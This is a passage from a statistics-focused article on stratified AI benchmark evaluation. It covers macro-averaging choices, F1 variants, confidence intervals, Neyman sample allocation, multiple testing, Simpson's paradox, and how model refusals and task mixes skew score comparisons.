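Puetz and colleagues used this score to compare the standard network with six methods designed for uneven data. LDS, for example, gives rare values more weight in training, and UVote trains several output modules and combines their predictions based on their estimated uncertainty.

| Method | Geometric mean of bMASE over nine tasks |
|---|---|
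| UVote | 0.173 |
| LDS | 0.200 |
| SQInv | 0.208 |
| Focal-L1 | 0.214 |
| Standard network | 0.216 |
| ConR | 0.234 |
| RnC | 0.331 |

Four of the six methods beat the standard network, but only UVote's 95% interval lies entirely below the standard network's. More than half of UVote's gain comes from one task, Monterey, where it cut the bMASE from 0.251 to 0.085. Without that task, UVote's average would be 11% below the standard network's instead of 20%. On PM10, where ordinary and balanced error differ so much, UVote barely lowered the bMASE (0.679 against 0.687), while LDS lowered it to 0.477.

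Changing the standard network's training procedure worked about as well as UVote and was much simpler. The standard network in the table was trained to minimise absolute error. In an appendix, Puetz and colleagues trained the same type of network with the benchmark's original procedure, which minimises squared error, and it scored 0.174. Squared error penalises large misses more heavily, and these often occur at rare values. To show that a special method is worthwhile, researchers should therefore compare it with this version too.

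Puetz and colleagues show that the choice of average changes the ranking of the four invented predictors, but they rank real methods only by bMASE, so their comparison doesn't show whether the choice changes their ranking too. Their plots show that LDS gains accuracy on high PM10 values but loses it on common ones, so its lead on that task would at least be smaller by ordinary MAE.

### The case for equal weights

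If evaluators don't know which difficulties or values matter most to users, equal weights may seem the natural default. Sun and colleagues prove a theorem that supports this choice. In their setup, one model's lead over another can be anything from −100 to +100 points at each difficulty z, where z runs from 0 to 1. The lead's plain average over the scale is ρ, but nobody knows at which difficulties the lead arises. The theorem shows that equal weights maximize the smallest measured lead possible under these conditions, because they always give ρ, while any other weights can give less.

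For example, suppose the easy, medium and hard levels have weights of 70%, 20% and 10%. If a model leads by 30 points on the hard level and ties on the others, it leads by 10 points in the plain average but by 3 in the weighted average. In the worst case with the same plain average, the model trails by 100 points on the easy level and leads by 30 on the medium level and 100 on the hard one, so it trails by 54 points in the weighted average.

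Moving part of the lead from a heavily weighted level to a lightly weighted one lowers the measured lead without changing ρ, but when all levels have equal weight, moving it doesn't affect the measured lead.

The theorem assumes that the plain average over the scale is the quantity to protect. If ρ were instead the average lead under a user's mix of 20% easy, 30% medium and 50% hard questions, the same argument would show that 20/30/50 weights are the safest. The theorem therefore supports matching the weights to the average one cares about, but it gives no independent reason to care about the plain average. Sun and colleagues describe equal weights as a default for when there is no prior information, and don't claim that they are always best.

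Equal weighting also depends on which difficulty scale the evaluators choose. Suppose a benchmark's IRT difficulties run from −3 to 3, so that the stretch from −1 to 1 is a third of the scale. Evaluators could just as well express difficulty as the failure rate of a model with ability 0. The scale would then run from 5% to 95%, and the items in the middle stretch would lie between 27% and 73%, which is 51% of the scale. If one model leads by 6 points in this stretch and trails by 4 elsewhere, it trails by 0.7 points overall on the first scale and leads by 1.1 on the second. If difficulty is an item's percentile rank, the items are evenly spread by definition, and equal weighting gives the micro-average.

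Using physical units still leaves a choice of scale. If pollution values run from 10 to 1,000, those above 100 make up 91% of the range on a linear scale but half of it on a logarithmic scale. The weights also depend on the ends of the range. Puetz and colleagues use the lowest and highest values in the test set, so a single extreme reading can lengthen the range and shift weight towards values that rarely occur.

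Kowatsch and colleagues make the value judgement explicit by defining balance relative to a chosen measure of how relevant each part of the range is. They say no measure is right for every task. If relevance means the length of an interval, a balanced dataset is spread evenly across the range. If it means how often values occur, every dataset is already balanced, and ordinary MAE is the appropriate score. For PM10, ordinary MAE describes the expected error in a randomly chosen hour. A warning service might want extra weight on concentrations near its alert threshold, which neither ordinary nor balanced MAE provides.

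### Details that change a macro-average

Even after choosing equal weights, evaluators have to make several decisions that can change the result.

A bin without test items has no score. Suppose there are four bins, the third is empty, and the others have errors of 2, 4 and 12. Leaving out the empty bin gives an average of 6, while counting it as zero gives 4.5 and makes the system look better than it is. Filling it with the average of its neighbours gives 6.5. Leaving the bin out is usually the clearest choice if the evaluators say how many bins they used. When they compare two test sets, they should include only the bins that have items in both.

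**Number of bins.** With a single bin, the macro-average equals the micro-average. Using more bins can move it a long way from there. On the counting benchmark CountQA, for example, Gemini 2.5 Pro's micro-average is 42.9% however the bins are drawn, but its macro-average varies:

| Bins | Macro-average |
|---|---|
| All five | 37.0% |
| Four, with the two highest merged | 42.3% |
| Four, with the two lowest merged | 32.6% |

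Merging two neighbouring bins can therefore move the result by about 5 points in either direction, although none of the model's answers has changed.

With large test sets and many bins, the exact division may matter less. Puetz and colleagues compared their binned score with one that uses a smooth curve instead of bins. On simulated test sets of at least 2,000 items, the two scores differed by 1% to 5%. Eight of their nine tasks have test sets at least that large, but the tyre task has only 280 items.

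**Nesting.** Many benchmarks have both classes and bins. Suppose a detector finds pedestrians in four distance bins with scores of 90%, 80%, 60% and 30%, and finds lorries, which appear only in the nearest bin, with a score of 95%. There are at least three ways to take a macro-average:

| Order of averaging | Weight of pedestrians | Result |
|---|---|---|
| All five class-and-distance groups at once | 80% | 71.0% |
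| Over distance within each class, then over classes | 50% | 80.0% |
| Over classes within each distance bin, then over bins | 87.5% | 65.6% |

All three would give the same result if every class appeared in every bin. Classes are often missing from some bins, so evaluators should state the order they used.

### Two scores called macro F1

Even the name of a score may not identify its formula. For a given class, precision is the share of the system's positive answers that are correct, and recall is the share of the class's items that the system finds. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision P and recall R, 2PR / (P + R), which is low if either is low.

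Opitz and Burst (2019), in *Macro F1 and Macro F1*, point out that researchers use two different formulas for the macro-average of F1:

- **Averaged F1:** compute F1 for each class, then take the average.
- **F1 of averages:** average precision and recall over the classes, then compute F1 from the two averages.

Both definitions of macro F1 are in use. *Graph Based Link Prediction between Human Phenotypes and Genes* (2021) gives the first, and *Sample Efficient Model Evaluation* (2021) gives the second.

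Suppose a test has 10 items with a disease and 90 without. System X labels 50 items as diseased, including all 10 that are. System Y labels 10 items as diseased, and 3 of them are.

| | Precision and recall, diseased | Precision and recall, healthy | Averaged F1 | F1 of averages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System X | 0.20 and 1.00 | 1.00 and 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.68 |
| System Y | 0.30 and 0.30 | 0.92 and 0.92 | 0.61 | 0.61 |

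Y has the higher averaged F1, but X has the higher F1 of averages because its high recall in one class makes up for its low recall in the other, and likewise for precision. F1 of averages is never lower than averaged F1, and the two are equal for Y because its precision equals its recall in each class.

According to *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics and a Critical Reflection* (2024), averaged F1 and the F1 of averages can differ by as much as 0.5. In an extreme case, a test has 1,000 items of one class and one item of another. A system assigns one item of the large class correctly and puts everything else in the small class. It gets 2 of 1,001 items right, and its averaged F1 is 0.002. But its average precision and average recall are both 0.50, so its F1 of averages is also 0.50.

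Averaged F1 is easier to use in a stratified report because it is the average of the class scores, so readers can see how much each class contributes. F1 of averages can't be split up this way. Evaluators should write out whichever formula they use.

### Reporting evenness beside the mean

No average shows how much the stratum scores differ from each other. Uzunoğlu and colleagues propose reporting a separate measure of evenness, called Harmony, beside accuracy. It runs from 0 to 1 and takes three steps to compute:

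1. Give each stratum a closeness value, c_k = exp(−((s_k − S) / b)²), where S is the micro-average. This is 1 if the stratum's score equals the overall score and falls towards 0 as the two move apart. The constant b sets how quickly it falls.
2. Multiply c_k by the stratum's share of the items, w_k, and divide by the sum of these products, so that the results p_k add up to 1.
3. Compute the entropy of these shares, divided by its largest possible value: H = −Σ p_k log p_k / log K.

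H is 1 if all the p_k are equal. It is low if a few strata dominate, either because they contain most of the items or because the other strata have very different scores.

For the invented benchmark, Harmony is 0.51 for model A and 0.56 for model B. B is more even, as expected, but the difference is small given that A scores 10% on hard questions and B scores 48%. One reason is that b depends on the spread of each model's own scores, so a wide spread lowers Harmony less than it would if b were fixed. If B had the same b as A, its Harmony would be 0.63.

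Harmony also combines the evenness of the scores with the evenness of the stratum sizes. A model with identical scores on all three levels would get only 0.73 on this benchmark, because 70% of the questions are easy. It would get 0.73 even if all three scores were 20%, so Harmony alone doesn't measure how well a model performs.

Uzunoğlu and colleagues intend Harmony mainly as a check on benchmarks. They applied it to 19 multiple-choice benchmarks and 36 models, using an algorithm to group questions into strata by similarities in each model's predictions. In ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, biology outweighs subjects such as physics and geography. When they removed near-duplicate questions, accuracy changed significantly on benchmarks with low Harmony but not on those with high Harmony. This evidence is weakened because they deliberately removed more questions where Harmony was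 low, up to half of the benchmark, compared with as little as 5% where it was high.

They also found that evenness doesn't reliably improve with model size. Larger models had higher Harmony in the Gemma and OLMo families but lower Harmony in the Qwen and Llama families.

Harmony is most useful for comparing many benchmarks with many strata each. For a few strata, the lowest score and the range are easier to understand. Model A's lowest score is 10% and its range is 86 points, while Model B's lowest score is 48% and its range is 42 points.

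## Deciding how many items each stratum needs

Each stratum has fewer items than the whole benchmark, so its score is usually less precise than the overall score. Evaluators have to decide how precise the stratum scores should be and how many items that requires.

### The margin of error of one stratum

The items in a stratum are usually a sample of the many similar items that could have been there, and another sample would give a somewhat different score. The standard error is the typical size of this variation. For n independent items marked right or wrong, with a score of s written as a fraction, it is

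SE = √(s(1 − s) / n)

The usual 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to each side of the score. This distance is the margin of error:

| Items in the stratum | Margin at 50% accuracy | Margin at 90% accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 17.9 points | 10.7 points |
| 100 | 9.8 points | 5.9 points |
| 400 | 4.9 points | 2.9 points |

Halving the margin takes four times as many items. A margin of 3 points at 50% accuracy takes 1,067 items in that stratum alone.

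### Small strata and scores near 0 or 100%

The usual interval is unreliable when a stratum has few items or a score near either end of the scale. Suppose a model's true accuracy is 95% and the stratum has 20 items. The model will get all 20 right 36% of the time. When it does, the formula gives a standard error of zero and an interval from 100% to 100%, which excludes the true value. Overall, this "95%" interval contains the true accuracy only 64% of the time.

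The problem is that the formula estimates the noise from the observed score. The Wilson interval instead tries every possible true accuracy θ, calculates the standard error from θ, and keeps the values for which the observed score is within 1.96 standard errors. For k correct answers out of n, and with z = 1.96, the result is

(k + z²/2) / (n + z²) ± z / (n + z²) × √(k(n − k)/n + z²/4)

For 19 correct answers out of 20, the centre is 20.92 / 23.84 = 87.7% and the margin is 11.4 points:

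| Correct out of 20 | Usual interval | Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 28.1% to 71.9% | 29.9% to 70.1% |
| 19 | 85.4% to 104.6% | 76.4% to 99.1% |
| 20 | 100% to 100% | 83.9% to 100% |

A simple Bayesian interval gives similar results. It first treats every accuracy as equally likely, so after k correct answers out of n, the true accuracy has a Beta(k + 1, n − k + 1) distribution. The interval is the middle 95% of that distribution. For 20 correct out of 20, it runs from 83.9% to 99.9%.

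In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals With Fewer Than a Few Hundred Datapoints*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) tested these methods on 80,000 simulated benchmarks with 3, 10, 30 or 100 questions. The CLT, or central limit theorem, justifies the usual interval for large samples. Even with 100 questions, the usual 95% interval contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time. Bootstrap intervals, which come from resampling the items, also contained the true accuracy too rarely on small benchmarks, while the Wilson and Bayesian intervals came close to the intended rate.

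The Wilson formula also gives the number of items needed to support a claim of near-perfect accuracy. Even a system that makes no errors needs 73 items for the lower limit to reach 95% and 381 for it to reach 99%.

### The precision of a macro-average

A macro-average combines precise and imprecise stratum scores with equal weight. The variance of a stratum score, which is the square of its standard error, is s_k(1 − s_k) / n_k. If the strata contain separate, independent items, the variance of the sum of their scores is the sum of their variances. Dividing the sum by K to get the average divides the standard error by K as well:

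SE(macro) = (1/K) × √(Σ s_k(1 − s_k) / n_k)

For model B on the invented benchmark, the three variances are 0.000129 for easy questions, 0.001008 for medium and 0.002496 for hard. They add up to 0.003633, whose square root is 0.0603, and a third of that is 2.0 percentage points. The hard questions contribute 69% of the variance although they are a tenth of the items.

The variance of the micro-average is the sum of the stratum variances, each multiplied by w_k², which gives a standard error of 1.1 points. This assumes the builder fixed the stratum sizes at 700, 200 and 100. If the builder had drawn 1,000 questions at random, the mix of strata would vary too, and the standard error would be 1.2 points.

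Equal weighting therefore makes the standard error 1.8 times as large. With the same mix of questions, the benchmark would need about 3,150 questions for its macro-average to be as precise as its micro-average is now. Adding only hard questions would improve the macro-average's precision with far fewer additions.

### Dividing a fixed budget

Suppose an evaluator can test up to 1,000 items and can choose how many come from each stratum. Proportional allocation gives each stratum the same share of the test as it has of the pool, and equal allocation gives every stratum the same number of items. Neyman allocation minimizes the standard error of a chosen average.

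If that average gives stratum k a weight of W_k, and scores on single items there have a standard deviation of σ_k, its variance is Σ W_k²σ_k² / n_k. One more item in stratum k lowers the variance by W_k²σ_k² / (n_k(n_k + 1)). Morikawa, Pervin and Kim (2026), in *TS-Neyman*, show that always adding the next item where this reduction is largest gives the best possible allocation. Apart from rounding, the result is

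n_k ∝ W_k σ_k

For right-or-wrong items, σ_k is √(s_k(1 − s_k)). If an item in stratum k costs c_k, the rule becomes n_k ∝ W_k σ_k / √c_k, so quadrupling the cost per item in one stratum halves its number of items relative to the other strata.

The table compares four allocations for model B. The 70/20/10 average is the micro-average of the original benchmark:

| Allocation | Easy, medium and hard items | SE of 70/20/10 average | SE of macro-average | Margin on hard items |
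|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional | 700, 200, 100 | 1.13 | 2.01 | 9.8 |
| Neyman for the 70/20/10 average | 600, 257, 143 | 1.11 | 1.73 | 8.2 |
| Equal | 333, 333, 334 | 1.28 | 1.34 | 5.4 |
| Neyman for the macro-average | 240, 360, 400 | 1.46 | 1.32 | 4.9 |

Equal allocation works almost as well as Neyman allocation for the macro-average, and proportional allocation works almost as well for the 70/20/10 average. This is because σ_k varies little, from 0.30 at 90% accuracy to 0.50 at 50%. Neyman allocation helps more when some strata have almost no errors, or when the score is a numerical error whose spread differs greatly between strata.

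The simpler rules also don't require knowing σ_k. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) shows that proportional allocation minimizes a bound on the micro-average's error, and this bound holds for any spread within the strata. With equal weights, the same derivation gives equal allocation.

### What happens when the spread is unknown

Neyman allocation requires σ_k, which in practice the evaluator has to guess because the items haven't been scored yet. *A Framework for Efficient Model Evaluation through Stratification, Sampling, and Estimation* (Fogliato, Patil and colleagues, 2024) tests how much a bad guess matters. The researchers estimated the accuracy of CLIP, an image classifier, on 34 tasks from a limited number of labelled images. They sorted the images into ten strata by the predicted chance that CLIP would be right, and used the same predictions to guess σ_k.

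Their supplement gives the results for each task. With CLIP's own confidence as the prediction, proportional allocation had between 57% and 102% of the squared error of a simple random sample. Neyman allocation had between 43% and 138%, and did worse than the random sample on 14 of the 34 tasks. On one of these, the predictions were close to 100% for a stratum that contained many errors, so Neyman allocation gave that stratum too few labels. Neyman allocation did much better with predictions from a stronger model, adjusted to match observed accuracy, and cut the squared error to as little as 12% of the random sample's. Fogliato and colleagues recommend proportional allocation as the default.

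Small trial samples, called pilots, can be an even worse guide. If a stratum has a 2% error rate, two pilot items will both be answered correctly 96% of the time. The estimated spread is then zero, and the evaluator will put almost all further items in other strata. In one of Morikawa and colleagues' simulations, with error rates from 2% to 35%, allocating by pilot estimates gave up to 79 times the squared error of the true Neyman allocation, while equal allocation gave at most 1.5 times. Their method, TS-Neyman, stayed within about 15% of the optimum. Before choosing each item, it randomly draws a plausible spread for every stratum, so a stratum with few observations still has a chance of being chosen. *Speculative Evaluation of Stochastic LLMs* (2026) cites an earlier theoretical result that small pilots can make estimated Neyman allocation less efficient than equal allocation.

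For language models, a cautious version seems to work. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation*, estimated a 9-billion-parameter model's accuracy on 3,000 exam questions. They formed five strata according to how much a smaller model's repeated answers varied. Averaged over budgets of 50 to 800 questions, the squared errors relative to a simple random sample were:

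| Allocation | Relative squared error |
|---|---|
| Proportional | 91.4% |
| Equal | 90.9% |
| Approximate Neyman | 83.7% |
| True Neyman, which requires all the answers | 82.8% |

Each estimated σ_k is at most 0.5, and the approximate rule adds 0.75 to it. Apart from rounding, no stratum can therefore be sampled at more than 1.67 times the rate of another, so a bad estimate does limited harm. Small differences in these results are probably noise. For example, at a budget of 100, the approximate rule appears to beat the true optimum by 5 points. The slight advantage of five strata over three or eight is probably noise too.

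All these experiments measure the precision of one overall average. A stratified report also needs a usable score for each stratum, and Neyman allocation may give very few items to a stratum that is small or has little spread. Morikawa and colleagues therefore recommend a minimum number of items per stratum. An evaluator could first give each stratum enough items to meet the largest acceptable margin of error, such as 100 items for a margin of 10 points, and then allocate the rest by whichever rule suits the overall average.

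### Items that share a source

The formulas so far assume independent items, but many benchmarks contain several versions of one problem or several questions about one text. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured the effect of this dependence on GSM-Symbolic, which creates variants of school mathematics problems from templates. The standard deviation of a small model's score across samples was 2.7 points with 100 problems from 100 templates, and 9.2 points with ten variants from each of ten templates.

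If every source supplies m items, and results on two items from the same source have a correlation of ρ, then n items are worth about

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. Qiu estimated ρ at 0.74, so 100 problems from ten templates are worth 100 / 7.66, or about 13. The usual 95% interval contained the correct score only 51% of the time. More variants hardly help, since going from five to ten per template lowers the standard deviation by about 2%.

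When a stratum has few sources, its own data can't show how much sources differ. Qiu instead estimated ρ from separate data and multiplied the width of the usual interval by √(1 + (m − 1)ρ), which was 2.8 in this case. This brought coverage on concentrated samples to between 93% and 98%.

The effect is much weaker on SWE-bench Verified, where tasks from the same software project had a typical ρ of about 0.04. Forty tasks from two projects still gave only about as much precision as 26 tasks drawn at random. Part of this loss comes from differences in difficulty between projects. Re-weighting the results by difficulty level lowered the standard deviation for the two-project samples from 9.0 points to about 5.5.

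### Repeated runs and retraining

Language models often answer the same question differently on different runs. Let V be the variance of the chance of success between items, and let R be the average of p(1 − p), where p is the chance of success on an item. With n items and r runs of each, the variance of the score is

V / n + R / (n × r)

More runs reduce only the second term. Suppose a stratum has 100 items, and the model has a 90% chance of success on half of them and a 10% chance on the rest. Then V is 0.16 and R is 0.09:

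| Runs per item | SE as an estimate for similar items | SE as an estimate for these 100 items |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0 points | 3.0 points |
| 10 | 4.1 points | 0.9 points |
| 100 | 4.0 points | 0.3 points |

Finding out whether the model can handle this kind of question requires more items, but repeated runs are enough if the goal is only to find out whether an update changed the results on these particular questions. *AI Evaluations Should be Grounded on a Theory of Capability* (2025) suggests dividing the runs by Neyman allocation, with each question as an equally weighted stratum, so that questions with more variable results get more runs.

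Retraining adds another source of noise. Training involves random choices controlled by a number called the seed, and a different seed produces a somewhat different model. Puetz and colleagues tested the ten versions of each sensor model, one per seed, on the same items and calculated the standard deviation of the error across seeds for each bin. On all nine tasks, this standard deviation tended to be larger in bins with fewer items, with rank correlations between −0.57 and −0.95.

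The table compares the average errors, with 95% margins for the mean of the ten seeds, in the parts of the range with many and few training examples:

| Task | Error, many examples | Error, few examples |
|---|---|---|
| PM10 | 38.0 ± 0.6 | 291.9 ± 36.5 |
| PM2.5 | 28.6 ± 1.4 | 159.8 ± 13.3 |
| Heart rate | 3.94 ± 0.11 | 5.76 ± 0.43 |
| Sideways speed, Monterey | 0.11 ± 0.02 | 0.44 ± 0.20 |

For PM10, the margin for an average of ten models is 1.5% of the error where examples are common and 12.5% where they are rare. A single model's error in the rare region would have a standard deviation of roughly 60, so a lucky seed could make a model look substantially better.

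Part of the correlation arises because a bin with few test items averages over fewer errors, so its score would vary more between seeds even if the predictions were equally unstable everywhere. Because the test items stayed the same, the margins also leave out the noise from the choice of items, which is larger in small bins too. Researchers who claim that a training method helps with rare values need several seeds as well as enough rare test items.

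### False alarms from many strata

The more strata an evaluator tests, the more likely it is that at least one will show an apparent failure by chance. Suppose an update changes nothing and an evaluator tests ten strata for a difference, each at the 5% level. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. With 20 strata it is about 64%.

The simplest remedy is to name the important strata before seeing any results. A developer worried about night-time pedestrians can test that stratum at the 5% level and treat surprising results in other strata as hypotheses to test on new items.

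If every stratum matters, the evaluator can apply a correction such as Bonferroni, which divides the 5% significance level by the number of tests, so each of ten strata is tested at the 0.5% level. This keeps the chance of any false alarm at or below 5%, even if the tests are not independent. But with ten strata, the confidence intervals become 43% wider, and restoring their original width takes about twice as many items.

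**Paired tests** can recover some of that precision. They compare two models item by item, so items that are hard for both add no noise to the difference. Suppose an old model gets 60 of 100 items right and a new one gets 70. Treated as separate samples, these scores give a p-value of about 0.14, which is the chance of a difference at least this large if the models were equally good. Suppose also that 14 answers went from wrong to right and four from right to wrong. If the models were equally good, each of these 18 changes would be equally likely to go either way, and a split at least as uneven as 14 to 4 would have a probability of only 0.03.

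That would pass a single test at the 5% level but not the Bonferroni threshold for ten strata. With the same rates of change, detecting the 10-point gain with 80% probability takes about 133 items for a single paired test and 226 with the Bonferroni correction. A single test on separate samples would need about 350 items for each model.

**Partial pooling** adjusts the scores instead of the tests. It moves each stratum score towards the overall score, with the largest moves in the smallest strata. One of Bowyer and colleagues' models for grouped questions leads to a simple formula:

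adjusted score = (n_k s_k + d S) / (n_k + d)

The constant d is larger when the strata's true scores are more similar, and it can be estimated from the results. If S is 80% and d is 20, a score of 50% moves to 70% in a stratum with ten items, but only to 53% in one with 200.

Pooling can hide the failures that a stratified report is meant to reveal. With d = 20, model A's 10% on hard questions would become 22%, although we don't expect hard questions to resemble the average question. For difficulty levels, pooling towards a fitted difficulty curve makes more sense than pooling towards the overall score. In either case, evaluators should print the unadjusted scores and the number of items beside the adjusted scores.

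## Separating difficulty from the mix of tasks

When two systems answer different kinds of items, their scores can differ by far more than chance would explain without showing which system is better. A difference that comes from the mix of items rather than from performance on similar items is a composition effect. Composition effects can also make one difficulty level look harder than another.

### When a reversal is impossible

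Suppose two systems answer the same items, and system B scores higher than system A in every stratum. B must then have the higher overall score too. Both systems have the same weights w_k, so B's overall lead is

S_B − S_A = Σ w_k (s_k,B − s_k,A)

No weight is negative and every difference in brackets is positive, so the sum is positive. This holds for the benchmark's weights, equal weights or any user's weights, as long as they are the same for both systems. *Simpson's Bias in NLP Training* (2021) calls this the sure-thing principle.

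The guarantee doesn't extend to precision, because overall precision weights each distance by its number of alarms, and two detectors can raise different numbers of alarms on the same pictures. Suppose detector A raises 900 alarms for nearby pedestrians, 90% of them correct, and 100 for distant ones, 50% correct. Detector B raises 300 nearby alarms, 95% correct, and 700 distant ones, 55% correct. B is more precise at both distances, but its overall precision is 67%, compared with 86% for A.

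### A worked reversal

For accuracy, a reversal requires the systems to have answered different mixes of items. This can happen when a system skips items, when evaluators use different test sets, or when a filter removes some of the outputs. In this invented example, A gets mostly easy items and B mostly hard ones:

| Stratum | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 810 of 900 = 90% | 95 of 100 = 95% |
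| Hard | 30 of 100 = 30% | 360 of 900 = 40% |
| All items | 840 of 1,000 = 84% | 455 of 1,000 = 45.5% |

B scores higher on both kinds of item but 38.5 points lower overall. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox, after Edward Simpson, who discussed such cases in 1951. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simpson's Paradox* (2021) gives an example from early in the Covid-19 pandemic. The share of patients who died was higher in Italy than in China, but within every age group it was higher in China.

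B can score below A overall even if the mixes differ less than this. If a share h of B's items is hard, B's overall score is 95 − 55h, which falls below A's 84% once h exceeds 20%, twice A's 10% share of hard items.

Evaluators who have only the stratum scores can still check whether a reversal is possible. A system's overall accuracy lies between its lowest and highest stratum scores, so if B's lowest score were above A's highest, A could not lead under any mix of tasks. Here B's lowest is 40% and A's highest is 90%, so A can lead under some mixes.

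### Scoring both systems on one mix

The repair is to give both systems the same weights. This is the re-weighted average again, and demographers, who use it to compare death rates in countries with older and younger populations, call it direct standardisation. HealthKnowledge, a public-health learning site, notes that the standard population can be one of those being compared or an outside one. The equivalent choices for systems A and B are:

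| Shared mix | System A | System B | B's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's items (90% easy, 10% hard) | 84% | 89.5% | 5.5 points |
| Half easy, half hard | 60% | 67.5% | 7.5 points |
| B's items (10% easy, 90% hard) | 36% | 45.5% | 9.5 points |

B leads under every mix because it leads in both strata.

Standardisation can't make up for missing data. With equal weights, B's 7.5-point lead has a 95% margin of error of about 5.3 points, and 71% of the variance comes from the 100 hard items that A answered.

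Evaluators can also calculate how much of the original gap came from the mix. *Oaxaca-Blinder meets Kitagawa* describes a method by the demographer Evelyn Kitagawa that splits the difference between two rates into two parts. In the notation used here, it is

S_B − S_A = Σ w̄_k Δs_k + Σ s̄_k Δw_k

where a bar means the average of the two systems' values and Δ means B's value minus A's. The first part is 0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × 10 = 7.5 points, the effect of better performance. The second is −0.8 × 92.5 + 0.8 × 35 = −46 points, the effect of the harder mix. Together they give the observed −38.5.

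The Mantel–Haenszel method combines the comparisons within strata in a different way. It estimates a single odds ratio, on the assumption that this ratio is about the same in every stratum. For each stratum, multiply B's correct answers by A's errors and divide by the stratum's total number of answers. Add up the results, and divide by the same sum with A and B exchanged:

(95 × 90 / 1,000 + 360 × 70 / 1,000) / (810 × 5 / 1,000 + 30 × 540 / 1,000) = 33.75 / 20.25 = 1.67

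B's odds of a correct answer are therefore about 1.67 times A's on items of the same difficulty. Without stratifying by difficulty, the odds ratio would be 0.16. The accompanying significance test gives a p-value of about 0.01. This version of the test is for systems that answered separate items, and a paired test is more suitable when they answered the same ones.

### Refused questions

Refusals can change the mix of questions a model answers, even when every model receives the same test. Okonkwo, Hodgson and colleagues gave four models the 1,273 questions of MedQA (*Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems*, 2026). Claude Fable 5 refused 222 of them. It scored 96.6% on the questions it answered, but 79.7% with refusals counted as errors, the lowest of the four. The other three models refused almost no questions and scored between 94.3% and 96.0% on the full test.

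Okonkwo and colleagues conclude that Fable 5 matches or exceeds the other models when it answers. But its 96.6% score covers only the 1,051 questions it answered, while the other models' scores cover all 1,273. The two sets also differ in their mix of questions, since 92% of the questions Fable 5 refused come from the basic-science part of the exam, compared with 45% of those it answered.

The published counts give only a range for the accuracy of GPT-5, the best of the other models, on the same 1,051 questions. GPT-5 made about 51 errors in total. Of the 258 questions that Fable 5 refused or got wrong, 222 were refusals and 36 were wrong answers. All three other models were right on 215 of the 258, which must include at least 179 of the refused questions. GPT-5 can therefore have made at most 43 of its errors on refused questions, so its accuracy on the rest was between 95.1% and 99.2%,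 and Fable 5's 96.6% could be higher or lower. Scoring GPT-5 on exactly those 1,051 questions would show which model did better.

Some evaluators avoid the problem by counting every refusal as an error. *JMed48k* (2026), a benchmark of Japanese medical licensing questions, does this so that models can't raise their accuracy by skipping difficult items. This keeps the mix the same, but readers can no longer tell from the score whether a model didn't know the answer or declined to give it. *JudgeSense* (2026), which tests language models as graders, reports worst-case bounds alongside the score on answered items. Fable 5's score on MedQA is 79.7% if all refusals count as wrong and 97.2% if they all count as right.

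The bounds become useless when a model answers very few items. In *EnigmaForge*, Eisner (2026) tested models on logic puzzles hidden in collections of documents. A content filter blocked Claude Fable 5.1 on 585 of 600 items, and the model scored between 0.91 and 1.00 on the 14 it answered. Claude Opus 5 refused all 120 items in formal notation but only some of those in prose, so its score on answered items doesn't cover formal notation. A table of refusals by item type would show this.

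### Systems that did different work

In records of real use, the systems being compared have rarely done the same tasks. *Comparing AI Coding Agents* (Pinna, Gong and colleagues, 2026) examined 7,156 pull requests, which are proposed changes to a software project, from five AI agents. Projects accepted 77.9% of OpenAI Codex's requests and 61.6% of Devin's. Among requests that dealt with software tests, however, they accepted 59.6% of Codex's and 64.7% of Devin's.

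Task type affects acceptance, since projects accepted 82.1% of documentation changes and 66.1% of new features. But this can skew a comparison between agents only if their mixes of tasks differ. Documentation ranged from 8.6% to 16.9% of requests, depending on the agent. Shifting that full 8.3-point difference from features to documentation would raise an agent's overall rate by only 0.083 × 16, or 1.3 points. Codex also led Devin by 83.0% to 45.6% on bug fixes alone, so the mix of task types is unlikely to explain most of its lead.

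The filter that selected the requests had a much larger effect. Pinna and colleagues started with 33,596 requests and kept only closed ones that came from projects with certain licences and had a review or comment from someone other than their creator. This kept 44% of GitHub Copilot's requests but only 9% of Codex's. *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (2026) reports acceptance rates in the full set of 43.0% for Copilot and 53.8% for Devin. In the filtered set, Copilot's rate is higher, at 68.0% to Devin's 61.6%. This may be partly because the full set counts requests still awaiting a decision as not accepted. Codex's rate on test-related requests was 84% before filtering and 59.6% after, so Devin's lead on those tasks may also depend on the filter.

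### The same effect between difficulty levels

If a benchmark's easy and hard levels contain different kinds of task, the difference between their scores may have little to do with difficulty. In *OCTAVE*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) found this in their own benchmark, in which AI agents write complete browser games. The benchmark has 180 games, each with ten requirements, such as enemies finding a new route after a wall falls. Another AI model reads the finished code and judges whether it meets each requirement.

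The researchers rated every requirement's design complexity on six features, including how many game systems interact and how demanding the algorithms are. They combined the ratings into one score, sorted the 1,800 requirements by it and divided the list into four levels of 450 each. They then tested 11 pairings of a model with the software that runs it as an agent.

The pooled pass rate fell from 39.54% at the easy level to 29.25% at the extreme level, a difference of −10.28 points before rounding. But the games come from four subsets with very different pass rates. The last row below applies the same subset shares at every level:

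| Subset | Requirements | Easy | Medium | Hard | Extreme | Extreme minus easy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Player requests, PC | 750 | 18.34% | 20.01% | 20.02% | 20.48% | +2.14 |
| Player requests, mobile | 750 | 37.80% | 34.67% | 35.95% | 36.69% | −1.11 |
| Based on commercial games | 200 | 56.91% | 49.12% | 47.92% | 49.73% | −7.18 |
| Designed by experts | 100 | 72.11% | 63.30% | 65.66% | 72.73% | +0.62 |
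| Pooled | 1,800 | 39.54% | 32.22% | 30.75% | 29.25% | −10.28 |
| With fixed subset shares | 1,800 | 33.72% | 31.76% | 32.29% | 33.39% | −0.33 |

The adjusted difference is the average of the four subset differences, weighted by their numbers of requirements:

(750 × 2.14 − 750 × 1.11 − 200 × 7.18 + 100 × 0.62) / 1,800 = −0.33

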